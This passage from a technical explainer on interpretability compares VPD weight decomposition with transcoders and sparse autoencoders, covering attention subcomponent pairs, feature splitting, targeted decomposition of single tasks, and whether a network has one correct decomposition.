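The methods have no common unit for counting parts. VPD uses separate subcomponents for the input and output matrices of an MLP layer, whereas one transcoder unit both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. An MLP subcomponent contains 3,840 numbers and a per-layer transcoder unit has 1,536 in its two directions, but a cross-layer unit with four write directions also has 3,840. The researchers therefore counted in three ways:

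- active parts per module, meaning subcomponents per weight matrix for VPD and units per layer for the transcoders
- active parts that contribute to the output of each MLP layer, which allows for VPD's two matrices and for units that write to several layers
- the total number of weights in the active parts

VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same level of sparsity on all three counts. But the test favoured VPD because it measured the model's final output, which VPD was trained to reproduce. The transcoders were trained, as they usually are, to reproduce the activations at each layer.

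The researchers then trained new transcoders on the final output, and VPD lost its lead. The results now depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's clean activations or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much the loss rose with per-layer transcoders in both setups.

| Method | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, inputs with earlier errors |
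|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the setup they were trained for but did far worse in the other. If they had copied what each MLP layer does, the setup should have made little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. Changing the setup had less effect on transcoders trained one at a time, with the rest of the model unchanged. Inserting one of these raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

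VPD's steadiness has two likely causes. Its parts come from the model's own weights and pass through the model's own nonlinear functions, so training can't easily make them compute something different. But VPD is also trained with random masks on random selections of matrices, which resembles both kinds of test. The transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, about one twenty-sixth of what VPD used, so longer training might have improved them. The comparison supports the claim that VPD stays closer to the original computation, but not that it generally needs fewer parts for the same accuracy.

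### Finding the odd one out

To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the researchers used intruder detection, an odd-one-out test like the one Cao, Pruinelli and Thai used. A language model must find the one text that doesn't activate a part, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For VPD, the researchers used causal importance to decide which texts activate a subcomponent.

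VPD's scores depended heavily on how small importances were treated. When any importance above zero counted as active, many of the examples had little in common. Counting only importances above 0.1 improved the scores greatly. VPD then did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way on each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The researchers justify the cut-off by noting that dropping the weak cases raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. The transcoders also have a cut-off, since they discard all but the strongest activations in each batch. Even so, the good scores apply only to a subcomponent's clear uses, not to every position where its predicted importance is above zero. They also may not carry over to other models, since Cao, Pruinelli and Thai found that VPD scored at chance level on a single matrix of the larger Gemma-2-2B.

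Intruder detection doesn't show what a part does with the inputs it responds to. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at how parts of different matrices interact, starting with attention.

### Attention scores as sums of pairs

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if the query and key matrices are sums of rank-one parts, the score is a sum too, with one term for each pair of a query part and a key part. Let x be the input at the position doing the looking and y the input at the position it looks at. Ignoring a fixed scaling factor, the score is

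score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·x) (u_c·R u_d) (v_d·y),

where c runs over the query parts and d over the key parts. The first factor is how strongly the query part reads from x, and the last is how strongly the key part reads from y. The middle factor measures how well their write directions match in this head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The model uses such rotations to keep track of word order, so the same pair can add a lot to the score at one distance and little at another.

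If a query part reads 3 from the current token, a key part reads 2 from an earlier one, and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 to the score. The softmax exponentiates scores, so this multiplies the attention to that position, relative to the others, by about 20. If the middle factor is only 0.1 at a greater distance, the pair adds 0.6 and multiplies the attention by about 1.8. If the key part reads nothing from the earlier token, the pair adds nothing, even if the query part reads a large value.

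The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents used in the second block form 720 pairs. The exact attention score also includes contributions from the subcomponents that aren't needed for any input and from the leftover part Δ of each matrix.

The formula also explains how one subcomponent can work in several heads. All six heads read from the same residual stream, so a subcomponent has a single read direction. Its write direction has 768 entries, 128 for each head, and the entries for several heads can be nonzero at once. In the second block, every query and key subcomponent in use had some weight in more than one head.

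Bushnaq and colleagues used the formula with the model's weights to estimate how strongly each pair interacts at each distance, taking only the usual signs of the readings from data. They also used the formula to calculate what each pair adds to the scores on a particular text, so they could leave out a pair and see how the attention changed.

### Looking at the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of the second block (counting from 0), which gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention. But other heads in the same block also attend to it considerably.

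Two subcomponents are responsible, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. They have the largest weights of any query and key subcomponents in the layer. They are active at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions respectively, so the pair hardly distinguishes between words. The variation comes from the middle factor in the formula, which is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This pattern appears in several heads and is strongest in head 1.

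Ablations supported this account. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, whereas removing any other query subcomponent did not visibly change the average attention pattern. Removing only this pair's contribution also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. The behaviour therefore depends on a pair of subcomponents that spans several heads, and studying head 1 alone would miss part of it.

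The researchers also asked why the model would use several heads for the same job. Each head can read from only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. What the heads read overlapped about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. This suggests that the heads carry different pieces of information from the recent past, which would let the layer move more information than a single head could. The evidence is weak, because the differences from random matrices were small.

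Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, as well as some common words such as "the" and "and", and the model needs it at 16 per cent of positions. The interaction is strongest at longer distances. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 can attend to ones much further away. The researchers suggest that attending to these boundaries helps the model close brackets or continue a list. The effect of query subcomponent 316 therefore depends on which key subcomponents are active at earlier positions.

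### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Both of these behaviours rely on a subcomponent that is almost always active. Query subcomponent 308 is more selective. It activates strongly on verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "remains", though the model often doesn't depend on it there. It is usually important in "it is" or "there was", but not in "he was" or "they are".

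The formula explains the difference. Query subcomponent 308 affects attention only if a matching key subcomponent is active at an earlier position, and it interacts most strongly with key subcomponents 218 and 485. Subcomponent 218 responds to "it", while 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In "he was excited", the query subcomponent responds strongly to "was", but neither key subcomponent responds much to "he", so their products with the query are small and removing the query subcomponent changes little. In "it was excited", the query subcomponent's interaction with key subcomponent 218 raises the attention from "was" to "it", which makes the query subcomponent important.

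These interactions occur mostly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5, so this behaviour is less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token. The two pairs overlap only partly. In a text containing "make it probable", the pair with key subcomponent 218 picked out "it", but the pair with key subcomponent 485 did not. The same value subcomponents tend to be important alongside both keys, but at least one is important only alongside key subcomponent 485.

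The detector is also crude. It doesn't distinguish the "it" in "it is unusual", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "it is mine", which refers to something. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers suspect that a better model would have a better detector. They don't know whether this one is crude because the model is small or because the second block is too early in the model for a more precise one.

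The evidence here is mostly observational, drawn from reading examples and calculating interactions, whereas the account of previous-token attention also rests on ablations of the query subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues plausibly suggest that the detector exists because "it is", "there is" and "he is" tend to lead to different kinds of text, but they did not trace how later layers use the information the detector moves.

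### From features to connections

A sparse autoencoder might also find a feature for "it" and another for forms of "to be", but the decomposition also shows how the two are connected. The read direction of key subcomponent 218 is the direction in the residual stream that the layer uses to detect "it". Its write direction is what the subcomponent adds to the key, and the dot product with the query subcomponent's write direction gives the strength of the match in each head and at each distance. These numbers come from the model's own weights, so anyone who doubts the account can change the weights and run the model again.

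Subcomponents also connect across layers. When the model reads "< u , v", it needs information about the open bracket to predict ">". In the second block, the previous-token pair and the boundary pair bring information from "<" to "v". In the third block, query subcomponents at "v" respond partly to this information, and they match key subcomponents at "<" that respond to opening brackets and similar marks. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the third block's attention output subcomponents at "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still gave substantial probability to a closing bracket, but it had lost the information about which kind. A list of features could include "inside angle brackets" without showing that the model builds this information in two stages or which weights each stage uses.

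The analysis is less complete for MLP layers than for attention layers. An attention score is an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents, so each pair's contribution has a definite size. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function comes between the input and output subcomponents, so the effect of one on another depends on what else is active. The researchers roughly estimated how often input subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same positions. Many of the strong overlaps were between subcomponents that their merging procedure had already grouped together, or involved a small set that interacted with nearly all the others. This suggests the interactions may be manageable, but the estimate doesn't measure how much any of them changes the model's output.

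## Finer parts, coarser parts and one task at a time

The key subcomponent that responds to "it" in the small language model could perhaps be split further, into one part for "it" at the start of a sentence and another for "it" elsewhere. It could also be merged with the query subcomponent it works with. A decomposition method therefore needs a way to set the size of its parts. Sparse autoencoders tend to produce finer parts as they get larger, whereas a rank-one part of the weights can be too coarse.

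### How autoencoder units split

In feature splitting, a large sparse autoencoder has several narrow units where a smaller one trained on the same activations has a single broad unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier research. A small autoencoder had one unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three units, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

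The finer units may correspond to finer features in the network, but training can reward narrow units even when the network has no such features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six units, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger autoencoder might learn nine units, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one.

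Suppose the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one. The vector for a blue square is then the sum of two of them and has length 1.41. If training penalises the total strength of the units, the six-unit autoencoder gets a penalty of 2 because it needs two units of strength 1, while the nine-unit autoencoder gets a penalty of 1.41 because it needs one unit of that strength. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the nine combinations even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

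A lower training loss is therefore poor evidence that a larger autoencoder has found the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an extreme case in which 1,000 randomly constructed units have a lower combined loss than the best possible set of two units.

The same pressure can leave gaps in what a unit detects, a problem researchers call absorption. If every mention of a dog involves both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature, an autoencoder can give its dog unit a direction that covers both. Its animal unit can then stay inactive on dogs, so it looks like a general animal detector but misses some animals. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, finding that this kind of training recovers features stably when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. "Animal"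 and "dog" break this condition, because a text without an animal can't contain a dog.

Splitting also makes units harder to test. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests each unit's role in attention separately. If a unit that would add 3 to an attention score is split into three equal units, each would add only 1, and all three might fall below the threshold for a noticeable effect. The paper suggests this as one possible reason why a smaller share of units passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B, whose autoencoder had 32,768 units, than in Gemma-2-9B, whose autoencoder had 16,384.

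Splitting sometimes reaches a limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tested autoencoders of many sizes on a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three small logical tasks. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or slightly more, the number of features levelled off as the autoencoders grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. The tasks limited how many meaningful features this network could have, which helped to identify a suitable penalty, but a language model provides no such limit. Goodfire also points to newer designs, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, that reduce splitting.

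### Taking autoencoder units apart again

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether smaller autoencoders were complete, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of the moved units overlapped with existing units and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced those units. Others usually improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 units had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart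 in the smaller autoencoder.

To test atomicity, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 units. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-autoencoder's units that made up an original unit, a language model picked the original from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-autoencoder's units also resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, so many units in large autoencoders seem to be combinations of units from smaller ones.

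This is good evidence that making autoencoders larger does not lead to a basic set of units, but weaker evidence that no such set exists. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. A direction's geometry also does not show how the network uses it. The direction for Einstein may be close to a sum of simpler directions, but the network could still have a separate mechanism that recognises his name. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

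### Giving a weight decomposition more room

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits its parts in the same way. They decomposed their language model four times, with about 19,000 to 156,000 available subcomponents, or half to four times as many as in the main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The earlier figure of about 10,000 was based on a different rule. Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per input also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

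VPD should behave differently because its training includes ablation tests of what happens when every unneeded subcomponent is partly on. Transcoder training includes no such test, since an inactive unit contributes exactly zero.

Suppose a weight matrix passes the three colours and three shapes on unchanged. Six rank-one parts, one for each colour and one for each shape, reproduce it exactly, and a blue square needs two of them. A part for blue squares could read along half the sum of "blue" and "square" and write the full sum. That part alone would produce the right output for a blue square, which seems to reduce the number of parts needed from two to one.

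A similar part for blue circles would also respond to a blue square, at half strength, because both are blue. If it stayed on, it would add half of "blue" and half of "circle" to the output. The result would be 1.5 times "blue", plus "square", plus half of "circle", a vector that is too long and points in the wrong direction. Random or adversarial masks would expose the error, so VPD can't use fewer parts this way.

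Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD. They point out that the false splitting in SPD's 100-function network did not come from adding capacity, so it is not an exception.

They also looked for splitting directly by comparing the write directions of parts in small and large decompositions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a close match. In the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0 per cent of units had more than one close match in the larger ones. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 per cent. This comparison overstates VPD's advantage because its subcomponents often lack even one close match in another run. Even when VPD runs differed only in their random starting values, the average best match between write directions had a similarity of only 0.48. The steady number of parts in use is stronger evidence against splitting in VPD.

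All of this evidence comes from small models, and a flat count in a small model does not guarantee distinct parts in a larger one. On a single matrix of Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues found that pairs of VPD parts shared on average 44 per cent of the kinds of token that activated either part, compared with 3 per cent for their own method. VPD's parts were also no more interpretable than chance, so the overlap may reflect a failed decomposition rather than splitting.

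### When one rank-one part does several jobs

Even a rank-one matrix can combine several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an artificial network that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time.

*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition*, a post on LessWrong, explains how such a network can work. Each layer contains several blocks of neurons. The input starts in one block, moves to a block in the next layer, and then alternates between these two positions. Extra neurons record which two blocks are in use and apply a large negative bias to the other blocks, so the ReLU sets them to zero. With eight blocks, there are 64 ordered pairs, and each pair can have its own weights and compute its own function. The post tests a version with 16,384 circuits.

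Suppose each block is a single neuron. One circuit might go from neuron 1 to neuron 1 of the next layer with a weight of 2, and another from neuron 1 to neuron 2 of the next layer with a weight of 5. Each is a rank-one matrix with one non-zero entry. Adding all eight circuits that start at neuron 1 gives a matrix with only one non-zero column, (2, 5, …), so the sum also has rank one.

VPD could therefore represent the eight circuits as one subcomponent, which would be important whenever any of them was in use. It could also represent them separately, in which case exactly one would be important each time. The importance penalty is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to separate them. The researchers saw signs of this problem in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input's dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and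 the other when it was strongly negative.

Other methods can also produce parts that are too coarse. When Cao and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 small with ASPD, one part of an induction head responded to any token that followed a name. They had hoped for more specific parts, such as one for the token after "John", and suggested that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

### A penalty on frequent use

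VPD uses its frequency penalty to separate such circuits. A subcomponent needed at s positions adds about s log₂(1 + s) to the penalty, so the penalty is larger for one subcomponent needed at many positions than for several that split those positions between them.

Suppose each of the eight circuits is used at 100 positions. The importance penalty counts 800 uses whether the circuits are separate or combined. The frequency penalty is 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700, for one combined part, and 8 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300, for eight separate parts. The frequency penalty therefore favors separating them during training.

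By itself, this penalty would also favor false splits, such as one copy of the "it" detector for news stories and another for fiction. The ablation tests rule these out. Two full-strength copies would add up to twice the original, so leaving the fiction copy on during a news story could double the effect. Two half-strength copies would both be needed in every text, which would raise both penalties. The eight circuits can separate because they write to different neurons, and the negative bias keeps the neurons of the seven unused circuits inactive.

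Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mostly by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of description length. Storing each number in a part with b bits leaves an error of about 2⁻ᵇ, which does damage at each of the s positions that need the part. If the damage grows with the nth power of the error, the total damage is proportional to s × 2⁻ⁿᵇ. To keep it below a fixed limit, b must grow as (log₂ s)/n. If n is 2, a part needed at four times as many positions takes one more bit per number. Counting these bits each time the part is used gives a total that grows like s log₂ s.

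This argument assumes that errors in all parts do similar damage, and it doesn't determine how much weight the penalty should get. The researchers found that too little weight gives fewer parts, each with several meanings. They are not confident that their formula is the best one, and they acknowledge that no one has a general measure of how simple a part's computation is, so rank and frequency of use may not capture other ways a part can be complicated.

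### Merging subcomponents into components

After training, Bushnaq and colleagues can merge subcomponents that belong to one mechanism, using a version of the description length from APD. If the subcomponents form k groups, the cost is

L = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α × rankᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i. As before, the two terms are the costs of identifying a group and of describing it.

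The procedure first rounds each subcomponent's importance to 1 if it is above 0.01 and to 0 otherwise. Each subcomponent starts as its own group, and a merged group counts as needed wherever any of its members is. It then calculates how merging each pair of groups would change the cost. It usually chooses one of the five or so best merges at random, because always taking the best one could lead to a poor grouping later. It keeps merging until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merges stopped reducing the cost.

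With α at 5 and about 1,000 groups, merging two equally used subcomponents helps if more than half of the positions that need one also need the other, the same threshold as in the earlier example. If 100 positions need each subcomponent and 80 need both, merging reduces the total from 3,000 bits to 2,400.

The procedure assumes that the rank of a merged group is the sum of its members' ranks. This saves computation, and it also happens to keep the eight circuits in separate groups. Their combined matrix actually has rank one, so with exact ranks a single group would take no more bits to describe than eight, and slightly fewer to identify. Minimizing description length would then mean merging the circuits, which the frequency penalty was designed to prevent.

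The results depend on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully. The procedure also can detect links only between subcomponents that are needed at the same position. In "it was excited", the query subcomponent that matters is at "was" and the matching key subcomponent is at "it", so the procedure misses their link even though they work together to direct attention. The same problem would affect the query and key parts of an induction head.

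Merging parts only after training also makes training stricter than it needs to be. The ablation tests can remove one half of a two-part mechanism while leaving the other half on, although a single mask for the whole mechanism might be enough. The researchers therefore suggest merging parts during training. They also suggest predicting each part's importance on a sliding scale, so that one decomposition could provide both a short, approximate description of a computation and a longer, more accurate one.

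### Decomposing one task at a time

A researcher studying one behaviour may not need all of a model's parts. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced targeted parameter decomposition, which finds only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs, called the target data.

Running an ordinary decomposition on the target data alone is not enough, because it doesn't constrain how the parts behave on other inputs. If every target input lies along (1, 0), a part that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) give the same results on the target data. But on an input of (0, 1), the first reads 0 and the second reads 5, so removing the second part would affect inputs that have nothing to do with the target.

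Targeted decomposition trains on a second stream of data as well, drawn from the model's general training text. Each matrix also has a catch-all part, which, like VPD's leftover part, makes up the difference from the original weights. The two streams treat it differently:

- On target data, an adversarial search can remove any amount of the catch-all part, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without relying on it.
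- On other data, the catch-all part stays fully on, so it can hold everything the target never uses.

The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams of data but not to the catch-all part. A mechanism used only on other data therefore incurs the least penalty in the catch-all part. The penalty also discourages subcomponents for the target from responding to unrelated text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried this on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They chose three of its inputs as the target and recovered exactly the three matching subcomponents of the MLP input matrix. The decomposition took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and five available subcomponents per matrix were enough.

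The recovered parts can be incomplete if the target is too narrow. In the five-feature toy model with an inserted identity matrix, a target with one feature gave a single rank-one part that passed on only that feature. A target with three features recovered the whole two-dimensional identity matrix.

### Two imports and a stylesheet language

The researchers then took the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed and targeted just two prompts of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". They decomposed the model for each prompt separately and for both together. If the method finds real mechanisms, the joint decomposition should contain roughly the same parts as the two separate ones combined.

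The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched a subcomponent from at least one of the separate runs. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, and 32 seemed to serve both. Two joint runs with different random starting values also agreed well. In a larger model with 12 blocks, the researchers used the same approach to erase or swap the two completions.

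The full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same prompts, so the 77 parts may not be the model's smallest mechanisms despite this consistency. One reason for the difference in number is that narrow data can hide distinctions between parts. Suppose two subcomponents in the same matrix always read 3 and 2 on the target and write along u₁ and u₂. Together they always add 3u₁ + 2u₂, so one rank-one part that writes in this combined direction can replace them. On more varied inputs, the two readings would change separately, and one part could no longer replace both. The choice of target therefore affects both which parts the method finds and how finely it divides the model.

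A broader test used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the comments from the CSS code so that the method would not pick up parts for ordinary English. The CSS decomposition produced 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and took about 7 per cent as much computation. A typical position needed about 90 of the 1,638.

They then ran a version of the model with only these 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, its predictions had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model's. On every other language they tested, including English and Python, the divergence was at least 2. The reduced model often defaulted to a single word, such as "the" in English. The subcomponents work much better for CSS than for the other languages, but a divergence of 0.6 is still substantial. It is more than twice the 0.23 in the earlier example,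 where the probability of the more likely token fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so removing them all would damage the rest of the model. The researchers looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS but rarely on general text. One helped predict units such as "px" and "%" after numbers, and another helped predict the hyphen after certain keywords. A third was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it seems to depend on both the spaces and the type of code. Removing any one of the three worsened the model's predictions on CSS but barely changed them in other languages.

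## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

For the same two Python prompts, the targeted decomposition used 77 subcomponents and the full one used 1,708. Asking which is right assumes that a right answer exists. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. For a decomposition, these standards include faithfulness, minimality and simplicity.

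### Differences that don't matter

Some differences between decompositions are harmless. A part that reads along (3, 1) and writes along (1, 2) is the same matrix as one that reads along (6, 2) and writes along (0.5, 1). Reversing the signs of both directions or reordering the parts also changes nothing.

Other changes alter the parts while preserving their sum. Let the columns of U be the write directions and the columns of V the read directions, so that W = UVᵀ. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, points out that replacing U with UL and V with V(L⁻¹)ᵀ leaves W unchanged for any invertible matrix L. In the earlier example, W has the rows (3, 2) and (6, 2), and one of its splits reads along (3, 1) and (0, 1). If L has these two read directions as its rows, the change turns this split into the split by columns. SVD requires perpendicular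 directions, which leaves only the signs open unless some singular values are equal.

A sparse method also has to determine which parts each input uses. In a sparse autoencoder, the list of active units and their strengths for one input is called a code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. The paper proves that stable directions do not guarantee stable codes. For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to give any vector in it. If there are four fixed directions and a code can use two of them, most vectors have six exact codes, one for each pair. Weight decompositions have a similar problem when either of two duplicate parts is enough, because two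 runs could find both parts but mark different ones as important.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which the codes are nearly unique. Directions that are active together must be distinct enough and occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

### A unique answer can still be wrong

Whether a network has one correct decomposition depends on whether the objective has a single best solution, whether training finds it, and whether that solution matches the network's own structure. In the two-feature example, SVD has a unique solution and finds it every time, but the solution doesn't match the network's structure because both of its parts mix the two features.

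In toy models, researchers can compare the parts with a known answer. Language models have no known answer, so researchers can only repeat the decomposition and see whether the results agree. Agreement doesn't show that the parts are correct, but Nelson and colleagues note that a method whose runs disagree can't be reliably recovering any true set. Runs may disagree because the objective has several equally good solutions or because training stopped short of the best one.

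Méloux and colleagues avoided the second possibility by studying networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed all its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. A single subnetwork could also have several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Each algorithm had perfect matches in several places.

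The search was exhaustive, so this ambiguity can't come from a poorly trained explanation. However, a subnetwork only had to work alone, which is a weaker standard than parameter decomposition uses. VPD's parts must also work when any amount of the unneeded parts remains. That would probably rule out some of the competing explanations, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

### Agreement between repeated runs

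Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model twice with different random starting values. For each part in one run, they found the part in the other with the highest cosine similarity, and they averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| Compared between two runs | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
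| VPD subcomponents after merging | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

Untrained VPD directions score about 0.13, because among thousands of random directions some are slightly similar by chance. VPD's runs therefore share a good deal of structure, but a typical direction has no close counterpart in the other run. The lower figure for whole matrices is to be expected, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25.

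How well separate runs of a method agree seems to depend more on the type of training than on whether the method decomposes weights or activations. VPD runs agree slightly better than runs of transcoders trained on the same kind of signal, and much worse than runs of transcoders trained to match each layer's activations. Matching activations gives training a specific target at every layer, whereas many different internal changes can have the same effect on the final output. But the transcoders with the best agreement are also prone to feature splitting, so high agreement doesn't prove that a method has found the network's own parts.

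Vigouroux and Sharkey found better agreement between two targeted decompositions of the same model for the numpy and pandas prompts. The read directions were very similar, while the write directions in the query and key matrices were somewhat less so. But the task was also far easier, with only two prompts of three tokens each, so the runs had many fewer ways to differ.

### Why two good runs can differ

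Some disagreement between decompositions is due to error. A run may stop before training has converged, or it may produce parts that give the right output by a different computation from the network's. Vigouroux and Sharkey also list causes of disagreement that need not be errors.

A mechanism of rank two or more has no preferred division into rank-one parts. One run might split a two-by-two identity matrix along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both splits are exact, but the best similarity is 0.71 between their directions and 0.5 between their parts. Merging the parts before comparing them would raise the score to 1. In the language model, merging raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, so either this ambiguity explains little of the disagreement between runs or the merging procedure missed many groups of parts that belong together.

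Query and key parts can also rotate together without changing attention. Suppose a query part and a key part both write along (1, 0), so the dot product of their write directions is 1. If both directions rotate by 30 degrees, the dot product is still 1. Ablations should discourage this, because they sometimes combine rotated parts of one matrix with the original version of the other, which lowers the dot product to 0.87. The weaker agreement in the query and key matrices suggests that some rotation remains, though duplicate mechanisms are another possible cause.

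Work on sparse autoencoders suggests a way to tell some of these causes apart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and a different random start. They counted a unit as reappearing in another run if that run had a unit with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs, but few units were near this average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. VPD's average of about 0.5 could result from a similar split.

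The unstable units were active at 0.18 per cent of positions on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did less damage than removing stable units, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because they were active less often.

Although the unstable units differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of activation space. The main directions of this space in one run also accounted well for the unstable units of another. The same effect appeared with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a low-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered that space but not the individual features. In GPT-2, the shared space was still large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the full width, so agreement on it leaves many possible sets of units.

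Much of the instability in autoencoders therefore plausibly comes from a choice between equally good sets of directions. If the same comparison showed that unmatched VPD parts from two runs covered the same space, the mismatch would more likely come from symmetry than from failed training.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They suggest that it might have a range of equally good sets of parts, all mechanistically faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs.

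### Letting activations choose the parts

Cao and colleagues responded to the same ambiguity in September 2026 with a method called ASPD. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which parts a model uses, and that its activations can supply the missing information. VPD uses data only through each part's effect on the final output, and ASPD adds a constraint that ties each part to a feature in the activations.

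Ideally, ASPD would measure how much each feature changes when it removes each part, and penalise parts that affect many features. With 36,864 features and as many parts, it would have to measure about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. Instead, it uses the code of a sparse autoencoder to switch the parts on and off. The code is a list of numbers that the encoder computes from the residual stream r, and about 32 of them are above zero at a typical position. Part c is fully on if entry c is above zero, and off otherwise.

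Let x be the input to the weight matrix, y = Wx its original output, and ŷ the sum of u_c(v_c·x) over the parts that are on. The loss is

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²,

averaged over positions, where r̂ is the decoder's reconstruction. The first term requires the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output, and the second requires the code to describe the activations. Sparsity needs no penalty of its own because the encoder keeps only its strongest entries.

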